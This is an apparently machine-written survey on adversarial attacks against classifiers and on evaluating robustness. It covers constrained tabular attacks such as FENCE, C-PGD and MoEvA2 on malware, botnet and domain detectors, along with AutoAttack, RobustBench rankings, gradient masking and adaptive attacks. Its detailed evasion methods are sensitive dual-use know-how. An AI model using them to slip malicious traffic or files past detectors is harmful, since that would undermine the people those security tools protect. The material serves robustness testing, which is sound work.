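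The exact projection isn't much harder to compute. It subtracts an amount θ from the size of each change, without going below zero, and then applies the caps. θ is chosen so that the total meets the limit. In the example, θ = 0.5 gives (1, 0.5). An attack only has to search for this one number, whatever the size of the image.

In practice, the inexact version succeeds about as often as exact projection. The preprint compares the two on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 CIFAR-100 images and 500 ImageNet images. Projecting in turn succeeded on 19.6%, 37.9% and 36.8% of them, respectively, and exact projection on 19.4%, 37.7% and 37.2%. Each difference is two images.

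Where the attack uses its allowance matters far more. The preprint's attack adds a term to the loss that rewards changes where the correct class's logit is most sensitive and penalises changes elsewhere. Without this term, success fell to 10.2%, 23.9% and 24.0%. The preprint's Auto-PGD baselines put only about 11% of their total change into the most sensitive tenth of the image, hardly more than an even spread would. Sign steps probably explain this, because each step is the same size in every channel.

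An attack designed for ℓ1 limits can solve the same problem without the extra term. Croce and Hein's ℓ1 Auto-PGD, adapted to these limits, was stronger than the preprint's own attack.

Another control shows that these searches can miss the best permitted image. Removing the per-channel caps enlarges the permitted set, so the best possible attack can't get weaker. Yet the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 19.6% to 18.3%, while on ImageNet it rose from 36.8% to 40.4%.

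### When the fields must agree

With pixels and ℓ1 limits, every correction moves a value towards its original without violating another constraint. But the fields of a record in a table often depend on each other, so correcting one field can make it inconsistent with another.

Suppose a network monitor records 300 bytes sent, 200 bytes received and a total of 500, and the attacker may change each field by up to 50. A gradient step moves the fields to 380, 190 and 560. Clipping each one separately gives 350, 190 and 550. Every field is within 50 of its original value, but 350 + 190 is 540, not 550, so no real traffic could have produced this record.

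The nearest record with a correct sum spreads the error of 10 equally over the three fields, which gives about 353.3, 193.3 and 546.7. That puts the first field outside its interval again, and clipping it back makes the sum wrong again, though by less. If the attacker keeps alternating between the two corrections, the record approaches 350, 195 and 545, which satisfies both rules.

This works because the rule is linear. Simonetto and colleagues give a harder example from their loan data, where the monthly instalment I depends on the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

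I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of about 332. If the attacker raises the amount to 11,000, the instalment must rise to about 365. The valid combinations of amount, rate, term and instalment form a curved surface, and a point halfway between two valid loans is usually not valid. There is no simple formula for the nearest valid loan, and alternating corrections lose the guarantees they have for linear rules.

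Their loan data has ten rules of this sort, seven of them non-linear, and 19 fields that the attacker can't change. Their data on botnets, networks of hijacked computers, has 360 rules. In their malware data, a file can't individually list more imported functions than the total number of imports it declares.

### FENCE: change one field and recompute the rest

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, keep the record valid throughout the search. They group linked fields into families, and for each family they name one representative field from which the attack works out the others. Each iteration goes as follows:

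1. Compute the gradient and pick the editable field with the largest entry.
2. If no other field depends on it, change it alone and project the record onto the ℓ2 distance limit.
3. If it belongs to a family, change the representative field and update the rest of the family to fit.
4. If the record is now too far from the original, halve the change and try again.

In the byte example, the bytes sent could be the representative. Raising them from 300 to 350 automatically raises the total to 550, so the sum stays correct.

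The published algorithm sets the size and direction of the change from the representative's slope alone, so the change can go in the wrong direction. If one more byte sent lowers the loss by 1 but one more byte in the total raises it by 3, then sending one more byte raises the loss by 2, because it also increases the total. The algorithm would still send more bytes. An attacker could avoid this by replacing the total with "sent plus received" before computing the gradient, which adds the two slopes together.

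FENCE was still very effective. One test used a network that classifies internet domains as malicious or harmless from 89 features, 31 of which the attacker could edit. The table gives success rates on 412 malicious domains at an ℓ2 distance of 20.

| Attack | Success | Follows the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| FENCE, fixed distance limit | 98.3% | Yes |
| FENCE, fields picked at random | 91.7% | Yes |
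| FENCE, distance as a penalty | 79% | Yes |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98% | No |
| Carlini-Wagner, linked fields repaired afterwards | 0.5% | Yes |

The last attack found only 2 adversarial examples out of 412, or about 0.5% (the paper prints 0.005%). Carlini and Wagner's attack had relied on combinations of values that can't occur, and once the repair removed them, the network almost always correctly classified the domain as malicious.

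Choosing fields at random lowered FENCE's success by only 6.6 points, so most of its success here comes from updating linked fields together. Replacing the fixed distance limit with a penalty lowered success by about 19 points, even though Chernikova and Oprea searched for the best penalty weight. Both versions follow the same rules about fields, so this is a fairly direct comparison of the two ways of handling distance.

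A record can follow all these rules and still be impractical to create. In one of FENCE's examples, the attack raises a domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait nearly nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge the difficulty and suggest making the field uneditable. The rules can also allow counts that aren't whole numbers. To illustrate an error in Carlini and Wagner's attack, Chernikova and Oprea correct the average number of connections to match the total, but leave that total at 233.56.

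FENCE's attack on botnet traffic is easier to carry out. The attacker may only add connections, so the existing malicious activity continues as before. At a distance of 16, 99% of attacks succeeded. In one example, adding 12 connections made the network classify the traffic as harmless.

This approach requires someone to define the families, the representatives and the update rules for each new kind of data.

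### C-PGD: subtract a penalty, then repair

Simonetto and colleagues wanted a method that needs only a list of rules. Their program translates each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys it:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a is at most b | max(0, a − b) |
| a equals b | the absolute value of a − b |
| Both of two rules hold | The sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules holds | The smaller of their penalties |

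Constrained Projected Gradient Descent (C-PGD) subtracts the sum of these penalties from the loss that PGD maximises. In each iteration it takes a sign step along the gradient of the difference, repairs some fields, and projects the record onto the distance limit. The gradient includes only convex penalties, which rules out formulas like the one for instalments. The repair step handles these formulas, for example by recalculating the instalment from the other fields.

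C-PGD and CGD both add a penalty to the loss. CGD penalises channels outside their intervals, while C-PGD penalises broken rules and still enforces the distance limit by projection. C-PGD projects after the repair, so the projection can disturb a field that the repair has just corrected.

Sign steps also make exact equalities hard to satisfy. In the byte example, the total was 10 too high after clipping. Suppose the step size is 4 and the penalty outweighs the loss in all three fields. C-PGD then lowers the total by 4 and raises each part by 4, which changes the error from +10 to −2. The next step reverses all three changes and returns the error to +10. The search never satisfies the rule exactly, just as PGD with a fixed step can miss a maximum inside the box.

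Results for two neural networks show how hard it is to satisfy both demands. "Valid" is the share of original records for which the attack found a version within the distance limit that obeys the rules. "Fools the network" is measured without checking the rules.

| Data | Attack | Valid | Fools the network | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| Loans | PGD, then a solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
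| Loans | C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| Loans | MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Botnets | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnets | PGD, then a solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnets | C-PGD | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| Botnets | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the loan data, the penalty and repair let C-PGD find valid records without making it worse at fooling the network. On the botnet data, they made C-PGD fool the network far less often than PGD, and it still found no valid records.

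MoEvA2, the strongest attack in the table, is a genetic algorithm. It starts with many copies of the original record, which is valid by definition, then repeatedly combines and mutates them. It scores each candidate on the probability of the malicious class, the distance from the original, and the total penalty for broken rules. It keeps candidates that no other candidate beats on all three.

MoEvA2 uses the same penalty functions as C-PGD, so those functions can't be the main reason for C-PGD's failure. Two other factors seem more important. First, C-PGD adds the penalties to the loss with no adjustable weight, so whichever term has the steeper slope determines the sign of the step. Second, even without any rules, PGD fooled the loan network on only 22% of applications, so gradient search was already weak there. Better control of the step size might help, as it did for Auto-PGD on images.

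MoEvA2 doesn't need gradients, so it also works on random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees. MoEvA2 found valid adversarial examples for 39.30% of files when attacking a random forest that detects malware. An existing attack that doesn't enforce the rules made the model misclassify 51.99%, but none of its examples were valid.

A tester who relied on PGD in either of these neural-network tests would have measured a success rate of zero and might have concluded that the network was secure.

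### What can a general-purpose solver add?

The solver in the table is Gurobi, a commercial program for optimisation under constraints. Simonetto and colleagues ran it after PGD had finished, to find a valid record close to PGD's result. On the botnet data it always found one, but the network classified them all correctly. Gurobi was given the rules for valid records but not the network, so its search did not favour records that the network would misclassify. FENCE's repaired Carlini-Wagner examples failed in much the same way.

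Another option is to give the solver the network's loss and the rules together. Some solvers, such as augmented Lagrangian methods, can handle smooth non-linear rules. They aren't guaranteed to find the best answer, but neither is any gradient attack on a deep network. Chernikova and Oprea's statement that standard optimisation methods can't directly solve problems with non-linear rules is therefore too strong in general.

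Sequential quadratic programming, another such family, can improve the loss and correct violations of the rules in the same step, which projection can't. At each step it replaces every rule with a linear approximation and looks for the change that most improves a simple model of the loss while obeying the approximations. Suppose the total number of bytes must equal the number of packets times their average size, and the record has 10 packets of 50 bytes. If a step adds one packet and raises the average size by one byte, the approximation sets the total to 500 + 50 + 10 = 560, but the correct total is 11 × 51 = 561. The next step removes this error of 1 while continuing to improve the loss, and the errors shrink as the steps get smaller.

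The attacker has to supply only the rules and their slopes, not a formula for the nearest valid record, a choice of representative fields or a hand-written repair. The solver also returns a multiplier for each rule, which a tester can use to check whether the search has met the first-order conditions.

All this takes more computation than clipping, which needs almost none. In its basic form, the method stores a table of curvatures with one entry for every pair of inputs. For FENCE's botnet data, with 756 features, that is about 570,000 entries. For a 224 by 224 colour image it is nearly 23 billion, or about 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. Versions that store only a few recent gradients avoid the table but still have to solve a smaller constrained problem at every step.

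A solver of this kind also needs slopes, so it can't directly handle fields restricted to whole numbers or categories. Gurobi can handle whole numbers, but only if the network itself is written out as constraints, which becomes impractical for large networks.

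## What does a stronger attack change in the verdict on a defence?

A stronger attack usually lowers the robust accuracy of a well-tested defence by about 0.1 percentage points. That can reverse the ranking of two defences with nearly equal scores, but it doesn't change the conclusion that a defence works. That conclusion changes when the earlier attacks failed for a reason unrelated to robustness, such as a gradient that is zero in almost every channel.

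### Upper and lower bounds

A network's true robust accuracy on a set of test images is the share it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers estimate this share from above and below. An attack gives an upper bound, because its search may miss adversarial examples.

A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness by proving that no permitted perturbation changes the network's decision on an image. Suppose the correct class leads by 2.0, and a calculation shows that no permitted perturbation can reduce the lead by more than 1.5. The image is then safe from every attack that stays within the limit, including attacks not yet invented. If the lead is only 1.0, the calculation doesn't show whether the image is safe, because the largest reduction a permitted perturbation can actually achieve may be far less than 1.5.

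Suppose a model classifies 550 of 1,000 images correctly under an attack, and 400 of the images are certified robust. Its true robust accuracy on these images is between 40% and 55%. A stronger attack that breaks another 20 images lowers the upper bound to 53% and leaves the lower bound at 40%.

Attacks give only upper bounds on robust accuracy, so they can't prove which of two defences is more robust. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, suggest first running an attack that needs little computation on a new defence. If its robust accuracy is already below that of an established defence under a more computationally intensive attack, the tester rejects it, because more computation can't raise its score. This saves time and is fair as long as the set of attacks stays the same. But a new kind of attack might lower the established defence's score further, and only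 a certificate for that defence could rule this out.

Both bounds also apply only to the images tested. With 10,000 images and a robust accuracy of about 67%, the choice of images alone typically moves the result by about half a point. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a test set of a million images and found that robustness on it differed significantly from robustness on the ImageNet test set. Their images come from a different collection, so the difference isn't due only to the number of images.

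### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in the same 2020 paper as Auto-PGD. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists AutoAttack's four parts as untargeted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, the targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradients.

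Pan and colleagues ran each part separately on Cui2023, a CIFAR-10 network. A forward pass runs the network once on an image, and a backward pass computes a gradient. The counts are averages per image.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 70.36% | 378 | 378 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 67.78% | 649 | 642 |
| FAB | 68.26% | 1,299 | 639 |
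| Square Attack | 74.05% | 3,873 | 0 |
| AutoAttack | 67.73% | 5,344 | 1,322 |

The parts add up to more passes than AutoAttack because AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that survived the previous ones. On this network, the other three parts together found only five images in 10,000 that Auto-PGD with DLR had missed. Square Attack was the weakest part and took the most forward passes. It is mainly useful on networks whose gradients mislead the other attacks.

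AutoAttack takes longest on the most robust networks, because it runs all four of its attacks on every image the network keeps classifying correctly. In the ℓ∞ tests by Scionis and colleagues, it needed about 192 passes per image on a network with 0% robust accuracy and about 6,700 on one with 67.8%. Pan and colleagues report that it took 114.6 and 177.0 hours on a single V100 graphics card for the two leading CIFAR-10 networks.

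Xie and colleagues note that AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the network took to train. They propose a single attack instead. Its loss is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. The gradient of this loss is a sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one towards the wrong class and one away from the correct class, each weighted by that class's probability. They report that the attack beat other single attacks on leading networks from RobustBench.

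RobustBench ranks its networks with AutoAttack, which is still the usual reference in 2026. *Auto-ART* (2026) took its reference scores from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in March, which used AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. In September, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) described AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool.

A high position on RobustBench doesn't necessarily mean that a training method is better. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely adopted framework of its kind, but points out that its entries differ in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic images. Any of these differences could explain why one network scores higher than another.

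### A cheaper attack that usually finds slightly more

The Constraint Relaxation Attack, which temporarily widens the perturbation limit during the search, gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench networks. Pan and colleagues used ℓ∞ limits of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Networks with lower robust accuracy | Reduction in forward passes | Reduction in backward passes |
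|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54 of 60 | 46.0 times | 18.6 times |
| CIFAR-100 | 28 of 30 | 27.1 times | 12.1 times |
| ImageNet | 13 of 15 | 31.2 times | 13.0 times |
| All | 95 of 105 | 38.3 times | 15.9 times |

The paper lists individual results for 50 of the networks, and most of the wins among these are small. The median improvement is 0.09 points, and the improvement is below 0.3 points on 47 of the 50. Two of the wins, both on CIFAR-100, are by 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000. AutoAttack did better on three of the 50, by at most 0.06 points.

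Most of AutoAttack's forward passes come from Square Attack, a gradient-free safeguard that the new attack lacks. Much of the 38-fold saving in forward passes comes from leaving it out, so the 16-fold saving in backward passes is a better measure of the new attack's efficiency as a gradient attack.

Giving up early on difficult images seems to account for much of the rest. After the first attempt, Pan and colleagues retried only images on which the attack had come close to succeeding. On Cui2023, the attack used an average of 62 backward passes per image. Running all 150 iterations for just one target on every image that survived would have raised the average to about 101. Skipping the difficult images is a sensible way to save time, but it is unrelated to widening the limit, and other attacks could do the same.

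On Cui2023, the new attack broke every image that AutoAttack broke and 18 more. AutoAttack missed ten of those 18 with all 100 random seeds, so luck doesn't explain all of the additional adversarial examples.

### When two defences change places

A slightly stronger attack can change a ranking if it affects one defence more than another. Bai2023 and Cui2023 are both among the leading CIFAR-10 networks in Pan and colleagues' comparison.

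| Network | AutoAttack | Constraint Relaxation Attack | Further images broken, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai2023 | 68.06% | 67.35% | 71 |
| Cui2023 | 67.73% | 67.55% | 18 |

Bai2023 leads by 0.33 points under AutoAttack but trails by 0.20 under the newer attack. The networks are the same in both tests, so Bai2023's lead came from adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

This doesn't prove that Cui2023 is more robust, because a third attack could reverse the order again. The gap is also small for a test of this size. If the two networks gave different results on 1,000 of the 10,000 images, the choice of test images alone would typically move the gap by about 0.3 points.

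The 50 listed networks form 550 pairs that share a dataset, and the newer attack reverses the order of only three. The other two reversed pairs were even closer under AutoAttack, with gaps of 0.03 and 0.07 points. A reader can still trust a lead of several points on the leaderboard, but should treat networks a few tenths of a point apart as tied.

The largest shifts may also point to defences that AutoAttack measures less well. Only three of the 50 networks lost more than 0.3 points. Two of them, both from Bai and colleagues, lost 0.71 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.35 on CIFAR-100. An unusually large shift is a good reason to try further attacks on a defence before comparing it with others.

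### Why use more than one attack?

Pooling attacks means counting an image as broken if any of them breaks it. The pooled robust accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy under the strongest attack alone, and it is often lower.

Lin and colleagues found that every attack they tried broke some images that all the others missed. The table shows the averages for DSL+20 at ε = 16/255 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The totals come from the paper's rounded counts.

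| Attack | Images broken | Broken by no other attack | Broken but missed by CGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 5,997 | 79 | 198 |
| Auto-PGD, Carlini-Wagner | 6,094 | 9 | 142 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 6,261 | 21 | 164 |
| Auto-PGD, minimal difference | 6,371 | 24 | 165 |
| CGD | 6,405 | 79 | – |

Auto-PGD with DLR was the weakest attack and broke about 400 fewer images than CGD, but each of them broke the same number of images that no other attack could. It would be the best of the four to run alongside CGD. Together they would break about 6,603 images, compared with 6,570 for CGD and Auto-PGD with the minimal difference loss, so a tester who kept only the strongest attacks would miss the better pair.

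Some of this benefit would come from running any attack a second time. Each attack kept breaking more images as Lin and colleagues added random starts, so a fair test would compare a pool of two attacks with two runs of the better one.

The attacks overlap much more in Pan and colleagues' tests. On Wang2023, another CIFAR-10 network, their attack broke 15 images that AutoAttack missed, and AutoAttack broke five that theirs missed. Pooling the two gives a robust accuracy of 67.16%, only 0.05 percentage points below the better attack's result alone. The overlap is greater partly because AutoAttack already pools several attacks, and partly because Lin and colleagues ran targeted attacks, which are harder.

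### The same attack in different code

Differences between implementations can be much larger than differences between attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Counting passes is fairer than counting iterations, because some attacks run the network several times per iteration.

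They scored each attack over a range of ε. As ε grows, robust accuracy falls from the network's ordinary accuracy to zero. A stronger attack makes it fall at smaller ε, which leaves a smaller area under the curve. The score compares this area with the area left by all the attacks pooled. For example, if a network's ordinary accuracy is 90% and the pool breaks every image by ε = 20/255, an attack that breaks no images would leave an area of 0.9 × 20 = 18, with ε measured in brightness levels. If the pool leaves an area of 6 and one attack leaves 7, that attack scores (18 − 7)/(18 − 6), or about 92%.

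With an ℓ∞ limit, targeted Auto-PGD came first on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. No attack reached 100% under any distance tested, which further supports pooling. The leading attacks all adapted their step size during the search, but only a few used momentum or Adam, the optimiser CGD uses.

The same algorithm could score very differently in different software libraries. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ1 limits, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% and the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART's version used five random starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could search at smaller limits. On ImageNet with ℓ∞ limits, Auto-PGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues observed that the library used the DLR loss by default and the original code used cross-entropy loss.

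These gaps would probably be smaller in a test at a single ε. Auto-PGD takes a fixed limit, so the benchmark had to run it repeatedly to find the smallest limit at which it succeeded, and every extra start added computation to that search. A wrong default setting may make a defence look stronger than it is without producing an error message, so a tester should first run an attack's code on a network with a known score.

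### Do the newest attack ensembles replace AutoAttack?

Scionis and colleagues built pools of minimum-norm attacks, which give robust accuracy at every ε. They started with seven attacks, including FMN, DDN, ALMA and a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, but not CGD. They built each pool greedily, repeatedly giving more passes to the attack that improved it most per additional pass. They used 17 networks to choose the pools and 13 others to test them, with 1,000 images per network.

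The table compares their largest pool, which uses up to 12,000 passes per image, with AutoAttack at its usual limits. A positive gain means their pool gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did.

| Distance | Average gain on the 13 test networks | At least as strong as AutoAttack, all 30 networks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.6 points | 20 |
| ℓ2 | 1.5 points | 29 |
| ℓ∞ | −0.2 points | 13 |

AutoAttack was therefore still slightly stronger under ℓ∞ and used fewer passes. But its lead averaged two images in 1,000, and a tester would have to rerun it for each new value of ε.

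The large gain under ℓ2 comes from networks whose training used other distances. None of the 13 test networks was trained only for ℓ2. Four of the other 17 were, and on these the two methods never differed by more than 0.1 points. The biggest gain in the ℓ2 tests, 4.8 points, was on an ImageNet network trained for ℓ∞. AutoAttack seems to miss little when the test uses the same distance as the training, as is usual on RobustBench.

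Under ℓ∞, tripling the number of passes from 4,000 to 12,000 also lowered robust accuracy by only about 0.1 points on average, even though 8,700 of the passes in the largest pool went to new random starts. A tester with limited time could reasonably stop well before 12,000 passes.

The choice of perturbation limit, ε, can affect a ranking far more than the choice between two strong attacks. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. At the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, a network trained for ℓ∞ led one trained for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ by 71.1% to 58.9%, but the second network was ahead at larger limits. Both results can be correct because the networks resist perturbations of different sizes. A tester should therefore report results across the whole range of ε, or at least explain the choice of ε.

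### What should an evaluation report?

A fair comparison tests every defence with the same attacks, number of passes, random starts and images. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the attack steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. With this reduced test, its accuracies came out about 0.5% above RobustBench's, a bigger difference than most of those between AutoAttack and the Constraint Relaxation Attack. Its own comparisons are still fair because every network had the same test, but comparing its scores with RobustBench's would favour the networks that had the easier test.

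The report should give the amount of tuning for each attack and the data used for it. A tester may adapt an attack to one defence, as Lin and colleagues did with CGD's threshold, but should then make a similar effort for the competing attacks. Choosing settings on some images or networks and testing on others, as Scionis and colleagues did, shows whether the settings work more generally.

Relative gains should be reported alongside the change in percentage points. CGD's 13.6% relative gain on ImageNet, for example, was less than 0.1 percentage points measured over all attempts. On Cui2023, the 18 additional images that Pan and colleagues found raise the number misclassified under AutoAttack by 0.6% and the error rate on the whole test set by 0.18 percentage points.

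A statistically significant gain can still be small. On Cui2023, the evidence that the newer attack is more effective is very strong, but the gain is only 0.18 points. The two attacks disagreed on 18 images, and all 18 favoured the newer attack. If each image were equally likely to favour either attack, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 130,000 tests. On Wang2023, the split was 15 to 5, and one at least this uneven would occur about once in 24 tests.

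The tester also has to check the final inputs in the form an attacker would use, whether that is a saved image file or a record whose fields must be consistent with each other.

### A small gain or a collapse?

If a stronger attack finds another ten or twenty adversarial examples in 10,000 images, the measured robustness of a sound defence stays almost the same. A much larger drop suggests that the first attack wasn't working. In Croce and Hein's tests, for example, one network's robust accuracy fell from 78.94% to about 40% when they replaced the attack's cross-entropy loss with one computed from the logits. The network still resisted some attacks, but about half of its apparent robustness had come from the choice of loss.

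A defence masks gradients when it makes them uninformative, whether on purpose or by accident. One simple test for this is to compare a gradient attack with Square Attack, which tries random changes instead of using gradients. If Square Attack does better than a gradient attack with full access to the network, the gradients are probably misleading. On Cui2023, Auto-PGD with DLR left 67.78% robust accuracy and Square Attack left 74.05%, so the gradient attack was stronger, as expected when gradients are useful.

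Another test is to raise ε until the attack should obviously succeed. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must then assign them all the same class, so it can be right on at most 10% of CIFAR-10's test images, which are divided equally among ten classes. If robust accuracy under an attack is still 30% at this limit, the attack's search has failed.

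Software can carry out some of these checks. A package called Indicators of Attack Failure, by Pintor and colleagues, looks for known failures in gradient attacks, which can come from uninformative gradients, unsuitable settings or faulty code. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* while studying whether networks with more parameters are more robust. Earlier studies had disagreed, and had relied on PGD without checking that it worked. Gupta and colleagues found no sign of a known failure in their tests, and the larger networks were more robust. The check made their result more credible, but it couldn't rule out a kind of failure that nobody had yet described.

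*Auto-ART* reports that an automated check detected masking in 11 of 12 known cases. The check uses the first-order measure that Wang and colleagues used to monitor PGD. Twelve cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the paper's margin of error extends down to a detection rate of 64%.

A fixed set of attacks can't reliably test every defence. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pools contain only gradient-based attacks, so their results aren't reliable for defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for such cases, but a search without gradients can be weaker. On Cui2023, it leaves robust accuracy at 74.05%, compared with 67.73% when the attack uses gradients. A defence that blocked only gradient attacks could therefore still look several points more robust than it is.

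The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for the particular defence. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness values before classifying the image. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient with respect to the original pixels is zero and PGD doesn't change the image. An adaptive attacker still rounds when running the network forward, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the pixels unchanged. This gives a useful direction, and the attacker can test each result on the real defence.

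Even a tester who tries this may miss an attack that works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose designers had generally tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. Changing how an attack handles the perturbation limit would not have helped against the rounding defence above, because the gradient would still be zero.
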